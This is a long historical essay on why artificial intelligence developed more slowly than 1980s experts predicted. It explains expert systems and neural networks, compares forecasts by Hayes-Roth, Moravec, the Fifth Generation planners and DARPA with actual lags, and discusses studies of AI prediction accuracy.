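# Why artificial intelligence developed more slowly than experts of the 1980s predicted

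## What did AI experts of the 1980s predict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as reasoning, recognizing what is in a picture or understanding a sentence. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s. In the early 1980s, large American companies set up AI groups, and Japan and the United States began ten-year programmes to build intelligent computers. Prominent researchers expected machines to reason, see, speak and advise like experts within about a decade, but most of these abilities came decades late.

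Experts in the 1980s made several kinds of predictions about AI. Some concerned products that companies would sell, and some concerned the goals of government programmes. A very few concerned human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do about the full range of intellectual work that people do. Judging any explanation for the delay requires knowing what these experts predicted. This includes the common explanation known as the software gap, the claim that the ability to program computers grew more slowly than their power.

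### How an expert system works

Most of the excitement was about the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow problem. Visitors to a museum exhibition in 1985–86 could try several. According to the Computer History Museum's wall text *Expert Systems*, these programs could bargain over a box of strawberries, recommend a wine or diagnose a disease, and each relied on hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from conversations with experts.

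Such a program has two parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and the facts of the case in hand. The inference engine is a general procedure that compares the rules with the facts and draws conclusions; it contains no knowledge of wine or disease itself. Three rules about oil spills, adapted from Hayes-Roth, in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey of the American industry from around 1984, are enough to show the engine at work:

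1. IF there is an oily sheen on the water, THEN consider an oil spill.
2. IF an oil spill is under consideration, AND there is no smell of petroleum and no slime to the touch, THEN rule it out.
3. IF only one explanation is left, THEN accept it.

Suppose, for example, that a harbour inspector types in "oily sheen", and a further rule has already added an algal bloom to the possible explanations. The engine compares the IF part of each rule in turn with the facts it has. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "possible oil spill" to the facts, which satisfies the first condition of rule 2. The engine has no information on smell or slime, so the program displays a question about each, and the inspector answers no to both. Rule 2 now matches in full, and the engine removes the oil spill. Only one explanation remains, so rule 3 matches and the program reports algae.

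Programmers call this forward chaining, because the engine works from facts towards a conclusion. An engine can also work backwards from a conclusion that somebody wants to test. It finds the rules that would establish the conclusion, then looks up or asks for the facts those rules need. Either way, every step uses a rule that a person wrote. An inspector who doubts the answer can have the program print the rules it used, and a specialist can then find and fix a bad rule without changing the engine.

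Knowledge engineering means filling the knowledge base with what experts know, written as rules a program can use. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the routine in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). The knowledge engineer interviews the expert, drafts rules, runs them on test cases, traces the chain of rules behind each mistake, and asks the expert again what should change.

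Hayes-Roth recommended using expert systems for problems that an expert can solve over the telephone in between three minutes and three hours, and warned against using them for problems on which experts disagree. The telephone condition excludes problems that require looking at things or handling them. Even within these limits, he described the expert systems of the day as "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with human experts. They did not reason from first principles, draw analogies, use common sense or learn from experience.

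### Neural networks, the approach outside the forecasts

Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligence from symbols, rules and logic written by people. The main alternative is the neural network, a program of many simple connected units, which learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the unit switches on.

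A single unit can serve for the oil spill. Let x₁ be 1 if there is a sheen on the water and 0 if there is none, and let x₂ do the same for the smell of petroleum. The unit reports oil if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.5

Say the weights start at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.3. The first training example is a patch of water with a sheen, no smell and, as it turned out, no oil. The unit computes 0.6, which is above 0.5, and wrongly reports oil. The training procedure then corrects each weight by a small step (here 0.2) times the error times the input:

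new weight = old weight + 0.2 × (correct answer − given answer) × input

The new weight for sheen is 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = 0.4. The weight for smell stays at 0.3 because its input was 0, so it did not contribute to the error. A sheen alone now scores 0.4, which no longer triggers a report, while sheen and smell together score 0.7, which does. The unit now behaves much as if someone had given it a rule requiring both signs. Practical networks have many units in layers, and training has to work out how much each of their many weights contributed to an error, but they also learn by correcting weights from examples.

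Few students of AI in the early 1980s would have learned about neural networks from their textbooks. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the leading textbook, by Patrick Winston of MIT, omitted them, and that Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not succeeded. Most of the decade's forecasts were therefore about symbolic AI. Neural networks, which forecasters had hardly considered, later delivered some of the abilities people had expected from expert systems.

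### Computer speed and the fear of a winter

MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, was the usual measure of computer speed in the 1980s. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A neural unit with a thousand inputs needs about a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions, so a 1-MIPS machine could work through at most about 500 such units per second. The measure is rough, since an instruction on one make of computer may do more work than an instruction on another.

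An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest after AI disappoints expectations. The term dates from the 1980s boom. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society. He spoke of "deep unease" among researchers who had been around for more than a few years. As Haigh recounts, McDermott then described a worst case for the next five years, though he thought it unlikely. Both government programmes would collapse, the startups would fail, the big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for anything connected with AI. He added that some people were calling this the AI winter, by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

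Historians disagree about how many AI winters there have been. Haigh recognizes one, a slump of about two decades that began at the end of the 1980s. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) that other histories count an earlier one from about 1973, when American defense funding fell and the British government withdrew support from AI research at all but two universities. Either way, by the 1980s senior people in the field had already lived through one round of disappointment, and several of them said so in public while the new optimism was at its height.

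### What companies expected to sell

The most quoted commercial forecast of the period came from Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Teknowledge, a Californian company that sold expert systems and tools for building them. The science writer John Horgan edited an article by Hayes-Roth for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1984. Decades later, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, Horgan recalled that Hayes-Roth expected AI to soon replace lawyers, doctors, financial specialists and other professionals.

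This is a recollection, and the printed wording may have been softer. The article was very probably part of *The machine as partner of the new professional*, a collection by Hayes-Roth, Wallich and colleagues (1984) in the June issue. Its subtitle presents expert systems as a rescue for people with more data than the mind can process, and adds that they "may soon usurp human roles". "May" is weaker than "will", and a system can take over a role without replacing the person who filled it. But the subtitle still suggests this could happen soon, and Hayes-Roth did not dispute the bolder version when Horgan went back to him in 1998 to ask how the predictions had held up.

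The reasoning behind such a forecast is easier to see in his industry survey, where Hayes-Roth offered some rules of thumb about how much knowledge a system needs:

| Number of rules | What they are enough for |
|---|---|
| 50 | An interesting demonstration, and sometimes a practical product |
| 250 | A convincing demonstration |
| 500–1,000 | Expert competence in a narrow area |
| 10,000 | Expertise in a profession |
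| 100,000 | The limits of human expertise |

He also estimated that the productivity of knowledge engineers, measured in working hours per rule, had doubled about every two years for 15 years. He did not draw up a timetable, but these figures imply one. At that rate, a team able to write 1,000 rules in 1984 could write 10,000 with the same effort after a little over three doublings, or between six and seven years, and 100,000 after as long again. A program with the expertise of a whole profession would therefore have been possible in about 1991, and one at the limits of human expertise before the end of the century.

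Seen this way, the prediction looks like an ordinary extrapolation. It assumed that the ten-thousandth rule would be no harder to add than the hundredth, despite having many more rules to agree with, and that what a lawyer or doctor knows consists of rules. Nobody had tested either assumption at that scale. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose laboratory had pioneered expert systems, was even more optimistic about how much knowledge a system would need. According to Haigh, he held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly capable professional.

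The predictions had some evidence behind them. The computer maker DEC used an expert system to configure customers' orders for its VAX machines. The system started with 480 rules, and Hayes-Roth cited the company's figure of $10 million in annual savings. But he estimated that in 1984 the United States had only about 70 expert systems at the prototype stage and about 15 being deployed, with some 40 senior knowledge engineers to build them. He expected the number being deployed to double within a year, which was a fast rate of growth but meant only about 15 more systems.

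He cited "many independent forecasts" suggesting that market demand would rise rapidly for at least a decade, and he expected steady, rapid growth until the turn of the century. He was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He foresaw no near-term breakthrough, thought that most consumer products would fail, and wrote that nobody could accurately predict how a new industry would develop. The advertising was less cautious. In *Machinery of the Mind*, George Johnson quotes one company's copywriter at the 1984 convention, where McDermott spoke of winter, announcing that AI had "finally come of age". Johnson heard much the same from other exhibitors.

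Not all leading academics agreed with the vendors. A 1984 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, reports that Marvin Minsky of MIT and Roger Schank of Yale thought expert systems rested largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computing had become cheap. They thought real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming. Two of the best-known people in the field thus anticipated something close to the software gap.

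### What governments set out to build

Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, was a ten-year government programme to build computers for logical reasoning. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of their 1983 book, describes the project's stated aim as producing machines for the 1990s that could converse in natural language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. The planners also wanted a prototype capable of between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. An inference is roughly one application of a rule.

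The United States responded with Strategic Computing, a programme that the defense research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993 to build machine intelligence. According to its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the planners envisioned a machine that would execute ten billion instructions per second (10,000 MIPS) and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". DARPA chose a self-driving vehicle as one of the test cases. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved. If he is right, the largest American AI effort of the decade was planned in the belief that slow hardware, rather than a software gap, was holding AI back.

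Feigenbaum and McCorduck did more than any other writers to turn the Japanese plan from a set of official goals, which ministries have reasons to set high, into a prediction. They said that the odds of success were better than they might seem. They compared the AI of their day to the motor car in 1890, a hand-built curiosity that Japan was about to mass-produce, and expected the new machines to raise the productivity of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude". They thought Japan might hold an unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world by the mid-1990s. They assumed that information technology doubled in power about every two years. Hayes-Roth claimed the same pace for the writing of rules, so by the optimists' figures software was keeping up.

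The book also described intelligent machines in daily life. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of the field, reviewed it in The New York Review of Books in October 1983 and quoted some of its scenes: a mechanical doctor to whom patients confide more freely than to a human one, a newspaper that learns what its reader wants to know, and a robot that bathes and feeds old people and never tires of their stories. These are illustrations without dates, so it would be unfair to judge them as forecasts. But they show how many ordinary human abilities the authors were willing to attribute to machines, when the working examples in 1983 configured computers and identified molecules.

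Two expert reviewers immediately doubted the timetable. Weizenbaum expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware within the decade, but thought the prospects of anything like full success were "very dim" if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a more technical objection in Reason's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He summarized their forecast as the claim that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s. He thought the Japanese plan to build parallel machines for logic was straightforward engineering and would very likely succeed, but that giving the machines common sense required scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he had visited the project's institute in Tokyo and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

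### Who predicted human-level AI?

Very few experts of the 1980s predicted that machines would soon be as capable as people, at least in print. The famous forecasts of such machines came from an earlier generation. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would outdo human scientists by 1978. Muehlhauser, who went back to many of the original texts, found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts after that discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the failure of the early forecasts had made them cautious. When a reporter asked Minsky about timing in 1981, he borrowed McCarthy's answer of somewhere between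 four and 400 years.

Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems that companies could sell. Part of his evidence is a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI or something like it, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. Two are by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), and one is by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain, then projected when computers would match it by extending the trend in computer power. They took that as the point at which something like human intelligence might be possible.

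Three is a strikingly low number, but it may understate how many forecasts were made. People with links to a single research institute assembled the collection, largely from forecasts that were easy to find, and Muehlhauser says he found several others in his own reading. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists were surveyed on when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years and 42% said more than 50. He knows of no comparable survey until 2005. Little is therefore known about what ordinary AI researchers privately expected in 1984, and the published forecasts come from people who had a reason to publish one.

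The distinction between narrow and general AI was also less clear at the time than it looks now, and Muehlhauser himself calls the evidence mixed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote of universal access to machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", which suggests something much broader than order processing. Douglas Lenat, a specialist in programs that make discoveries, launched a project called Cyc that aimed at breadth. Haigh reports that Lenat estimated it would take about 2,000 person-years to put an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge into a machine, which could then learn the rest by reading. A reader at the time could easily have expected general intelligence. But when writers during the boom predicted a specific ability by a specific date, it was nearly always something narrower, and Muehlhauser seems right about that.

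Raj Reddy's presidential address to the same professional society, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), does not fit well into any of these groups. It listed "grand challenges" to motivate research, ranging from a world-champion chess machine, which came soon afterwards, to self-replicating systems, which *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, a 2021 review, still lists as unfinished. A challenge is a goal for the field, so failure to meet one by a given year is a failed forecast only if somebody named that year.

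### Late by which standard?

An explanation of why AI was late has to fit the specific prediction that failed. Slow computers, for example, are unlikely to explain the shortfall in expert systems. These programs already ran on the machines of 1984 and saved their owners money. To meet Hayes-Roth's timetable, they needed ten or a hundred times as many rules. The first explanations to consider for why they did not replace lawyers and doctors are the cost of writing rules and the possibility that rules cannot capture what professionals know.

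The government programmes are a better test of the software gap because their planners treated faster hardware as a large part of what was missing. The planners also named abilities and a decade in which to achieve them, so the delays in speech, vision and language can be assessed separately. If the faster hardware arrived on time but the abilities did not, something other than speed was holding them back.

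Moravec's and Waltz's forecasts could have been wrong for two reasons. The brain may need more computing power than they estimated, in which case sufficient hardware would arrive later than they forecast and programmers are not to blame for the delay. Or enough computing power may have arrived roughly when they expected, but no program could use it, so the software gap alone would explain the delay. Neither would show that AI researchers of the 1980s as a group misjudged when human-level AI would arrive, since hardly any of them had predicted a date.

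## How late was AI, and how much of the lag lay in the forecasts?

Some of the advances that researchers of the 1980s hoped for came early, some came a few years late, and others came decades late or have still not come. Measuring each lag requires a due date, which the forecasters did not always give. In *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, Ganesh Mani treats Reddy's 1988 challenges as goals for the following thirty years, so they fall due in 2018. The Strategic Computing vehicle falls due in 1993, when the programme ended. The Japanese planners spoke of machines for the 1990s, so the table uses a due date of 1999. Hayes-Roth named no year, but his figures imply a program with the expertise of a whole profession by about 1991.

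| Prediction | Who made it | Expected by | Achieved | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine beats the world chess champion | Reddy | 2018 | 1997 | 21 years early |
| Computers turn speech into text | Fifth Generation planners | 1999 | By 1998 | None |
| Computers converse in ordinary language | Fifth Generation planners | 1999 | 2022 | 23 years |
| A vehicle drives itself | DARPA | 1993 | 2005 in the desert, 2020 as a public taxi | 12 to 27 years |
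| A telephone translates between two speakers | Reddy | 2018 | Mostly, by 2021 | 3 years at most |
| Accident-avoiding cars cut the road death rate by 80–90% | Reddy | 2018 | Not yet | 8 years so far |
| A computer makes a major mathematical discovery | Reddy | 2018 | 2026 | 8 years |
| Programs replace doctors and lawyers | Hayes-Roth | About 1991 | Not yet | 35 years so far |

### What arrived, and when

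IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, thirty years after the date Simon had forecast in 1957. By the 1980s, though, progress in computer chess had become fairly predictable. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The rating rose steadily. Its largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress and was partly due to new hardware.

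Speech recognition also kept roughly to schedule. In 1992 Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. Six years later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reported that shops sold several practical dictation systems for personal computers. But the Japanese planners had wanted machines that understood speech rather than only transcribing it. Computers that could hold an open-ended conversation reached the public with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022.

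DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. It returned to the problem in 2004 with a desert race, which no team finished. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in 2007 the entrants drove 60 miles on an urban course among other traffic. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Reddy had asked for a car safe enough to cut the rate of road deaths by 80 to 90%, which is harder to deliver. Between 1988 and 2018 the American rate fell by 27% per person and 51% per mile driven, and Mani credits part of the decline to airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving.

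By 2021 Mani considered the translating telephone nearly finished, since anyone could use a phone app as an interpreter, although it still failed on metaphors and technical speech. He was less impressed by progress in mathematics, where computers had made only minor discoveries, and he thought a major result unknown to human mathematicians would be a significant step. One came in October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*).

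The predictions about professional advice missed by the most. When Horgan asked Hayes-Roth in 1998 how his forecasts had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and answered, "You've got a mean streak." Scientific American also reports his explanation that a program built for one specialized task cannot easily be adapted to another. Today's chatbots do not have that limitation, and people consult them about illnesses and contracts every day, but the chatbots have not replaced the professions. In October 2026, Utah began to let an AI issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It may prescribe only a short list of acne treatments, and a doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

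In late 2026, AI converses fluently, translates, drives taxis, writes software and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR (November 2026). Whether this is human-level AI depends on the definition, but leading researchers still speak of human-level AI as something in the future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that machines would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). By that he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental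 work people can typically do.

### Forecasts from computing trends

Moravec's forecasts have aged much better than Hayes-Roth's. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer that matches it must execute

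100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec then extended the trend in computing power per dollar and concluded in 1998 that cheap machines would reach this figure in the 2020s. A similar calculation in *Mind Children*, ten years earlier, had pointed to a supercomputer before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

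If Legg's current estimate is about right, human-level AI will arrive within the window Moravec gave in 1988. By contrast, Hayes-Roth's figures implied that AI would have the expertise of a whole profession in about 1991.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. It rests on very few forecasters, and a forecast of 2030 has had less time to fail than a forecast of 1991. Moravec was also predicting when the hardware would arrive, and his calculation didn't show that anyone would know what to run on it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) makes this objection in general terms by distinguishing "grind", which is progress that comes from enough work and money, from insight, which is progress that requires a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Forecasters who predict human-level AI from computer speed treat the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong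 and Sotala found that they often fail to show that no new insight is needed.

Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical conjecture that was unproved when they wrote. They thought nobody could say how long a solution would take, although the problem's age suggested that one was not imminent.

Chess fits the distinction well. Its progress came almost entirely from grind, so a trend line would have served a forecaster better than an opinion. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* describes a later paper he wrote with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which reached the same view from five case studies. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. But Hayes-Roth's rules of thumb were also an explicit model. He extrapolated the supply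 of rules as Moravec extrapolated the supply of computing power. The difference is that computing power kept growing at roughly the expected rate and proved useful to a kind of program that neither forecast depended on.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from before the boom. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists on human-level AI. The full answers, with the calendar years they imply, were:

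| Time expected | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Computers had not reached adult human intelligence by 2022, so the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer was 50 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, the median computer scientist's 50-year forecast from 1972 will have been off by six years.

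The poll was crude. It apparently offered only five possible answers, so people who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The poll is still better evidence than the famous quotations, because it had more than sixty respondents, while the main collection of published forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980.

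People who volunteer a forecast also tend to give earlier dates than people who are asked for one. AI Impacts (2015) compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public statements by similar groups of people. In about half of them, the dates were later than in the statements by roughly a decade, and in the rest they were about the same. AI Impacts had expected this gap because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. The comparison is rough, and most of the material is from after 2000, but there is no obvious reason why the 1980s would have been different.

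How late AI was depends heavily on which forecast you use. Human-level AI is a few years late by the median forecast from 1972. By the promises companies and governments made a decade later, conversation and driving were 12 to 27 years late, and automated professionals were more than 27 years late. The best-remembered forecasts were bolder than the field's opinion, as far as that opinion was recorded.

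### The rewards for promising much

In the early 1980s a bold forecast could attract a great deal of public money. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national programme by presenting Japan's project as an economic threat. He warned that without massive public investment, Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and he asked for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, calls the campaign hugely successful and adds that Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress with promises of direct military applications. Congress probably would not have paid as much for a ten-year project to find out whether machines could acquire common sense, though that would have been closer to McCarthy's view of the problem.

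Scarce funding led researchers to exaggerate, just as plentiful funding did. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In the same interview, which Muehlhauser quotes, Winston worried that the new fad would end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

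None of this shows that the optimists were insincere. Haigh reports that Feigenbaum still defends his figure of a few hundred rules, though he no longer has anything to gain from it. At the 1984 panel on the "Dark Ages of AI", Schank admitted that he had not solved the problems he had expected to solve within ten years. He recalled that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him a decade earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years.

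More likely, the money favoured optimistic forecasts that people already believed. A funding agency looking for a ten-year programme has more use for optimistic researchers than for cautious ones. The optimists' expectations then become the official goals, and later the standard by which everyone judges the field. This explains why the due dates were so early, but not why conversational AI took until 2022.

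### First steps and hopeful names

Optimists' programs worked, which also gave them a reason for confidence that had nothing to do with money. This led to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a continuous path to real intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

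The usual obstacle after an early success was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten possible actions at each step has 100 sequences to examine when it looks two steps ahead, and ten billion when it looks ten ahead. A demonstration with a few objects keeps the number of sequences manageable, but a real office or street produces too many to examine. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, from 1971, answered typed questions about a table of toy blocks so well that researchers hoped its methods would lead to a general understanding of language. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the published dialogue and that the program was never robust, even with blocks.

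Hayes-Roth's table of rules rests on a similar assumption, that a program with 500 rules is a twentieth of the way to one with 10,000. *Fortune* described the fallacy by name in 1982, so investors could have read about it before the boom peaked.

Misleading names made the mistake easier to make. Drew McDermott, who chaired the 1984 panel, had complained in 1976 about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so convince themselves that it understands something. He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell adopts his term for such labels, "wishful mnemonics". The Fifth Generation plan used many of them. Readers told that a machine will "understand" speech imagine what a person does, and planners who have a program with that label may think much of the work is done.

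The argument has a weakness, though, because some first steps do lead to major advances. In 2021, Mitchell's examples of the fallacy included a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Five years later, OpenAI's models were proving conjectures that specialists had failed to prove. The fallacy explains why a good demonstration is poor evidence of when a goal will be reached, but it doesn't help forecasters tell at the time whether a program will lead to further advances, as GPT-3 did and SHRDLU did not.

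### When a solved problem stops counting as AI

Part of the apparent delay came from changes in what people counted as AI. Early researchers believed that finding the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled in 1983. But the machine that finally beat the champion could do nothing else, and chess lost most of its standing as a test of intelligence. In 1984 Schank described the same shift at his own company, where the products looked less like AI as the staff learned more about making them.

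After the boom, researchers had a practical reason to avoid the term "artificial intelligence". Mitchell, who received her doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave it off her job applications. People working on neural networks called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. Meanwhile, technologies appeared that many people in 1960 would have called AI. Programs that could read most printed text arrived at the end of the 1980s, and by 1998 the Post Office was using handwriting recognition to sort mail.

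Anyone who counted only work called AI would thus have seen almost nothing between 1990 and 2010. Including work that went by other names is a worthwhile but modest correction. The table at the start of this section counts abilities regardless of what their makers called them, and it still shows long lags in conversation and driving.

### Studies of past forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to measure how good forecasts about AI are, using a database of 257 predictions published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

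One possible explanation for forecasts that put human-level AI about twenty years away is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. The data did not support another explanation, that people predict human-level AI for the end of their own lives, in time to be saved by it. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

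But the comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The comparison instead used a column recording how each person arrived at the prediction, where "expert authority" meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

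Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasts by occupation. The share that placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working specifically on general AI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but in these figures mainstream AI researchers were much less likely than futurists to predict that AI was about twenty years away. That is nearly the opposite of what the paper had suggested about experts.

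What survives is weaker. The forecasts differ from one another by a century or so, and as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says, many of them must therefore be wrong, even if the collection as a whole is informative. The very early forecasters also do seem to have been unusually optimistic. In its cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts found that all six of the earliest predictions gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling on either side, the probability of that would be

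(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Forecasts of human-level AI are also likely to be poor whoever makes them. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into the conditions under which experts learn to make good judgements, and feedback is among the most important. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets no such correction and has no earlier cases to practise on.

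Muehlhauser doubts that anyone should read much into the patterns in this collection. He sorted its 65 forecasts by origin: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011–12. He gives 29 for the remainder, but this must be a slip for 19, which brings the total to 65 and matches his statement that the three named groups make up about 70%. A sample drawn mostly from two circles of acquaintances and one series of interviews cannot represent the field. It is almost useless for the 1980s, because it contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 and none about dictation, vehicles or expert systems.

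### Experts who expected less

The most notorious AI forecast may never have been made. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky had told him to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once, wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later still said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser finds good reasons to distrust the article. It misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as fit to explore the moon when it could barely navigate a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent much time with Darrach said Darrach had invented many of the quotations. The forecast still entered the data, and Grace lists Darrach, a journalist, among the "experts" in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison.

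Even if the denial is true, Minsky was not cautious in his forecasts. Nobody disputes that he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Other quotations read differently when more of the text is included. Mitchell cites Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and dealing with others face to face. Mitchell presents Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as an optimist who in 1961 expected something like the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser presents him as a sceptic who thought in the same year that pattern recognition and language translation might need an entirely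 different type of computer. Both quote accurately, and a historian could select accurate quotations to make the experts look either foolish or wise.

By the 1980s the doubters included some of the most senior people in the field, and at the 1984 panel they described how the boom would end. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. McDermott's phrase "AI winter" is the most quoted part, but he thought one unlikely, whereas Schank had said yes when a former student asked whether he thought doomsday was coming.

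He also explained how it would come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they were hiring staff who had read a book on the subject. These groups would produce less than their employers expected. The companies' presidents would then complain to people around the Secretary of Defense, well above the officials who understood the research. He said AI might deliver what they wanted but take more years than anyone expected.

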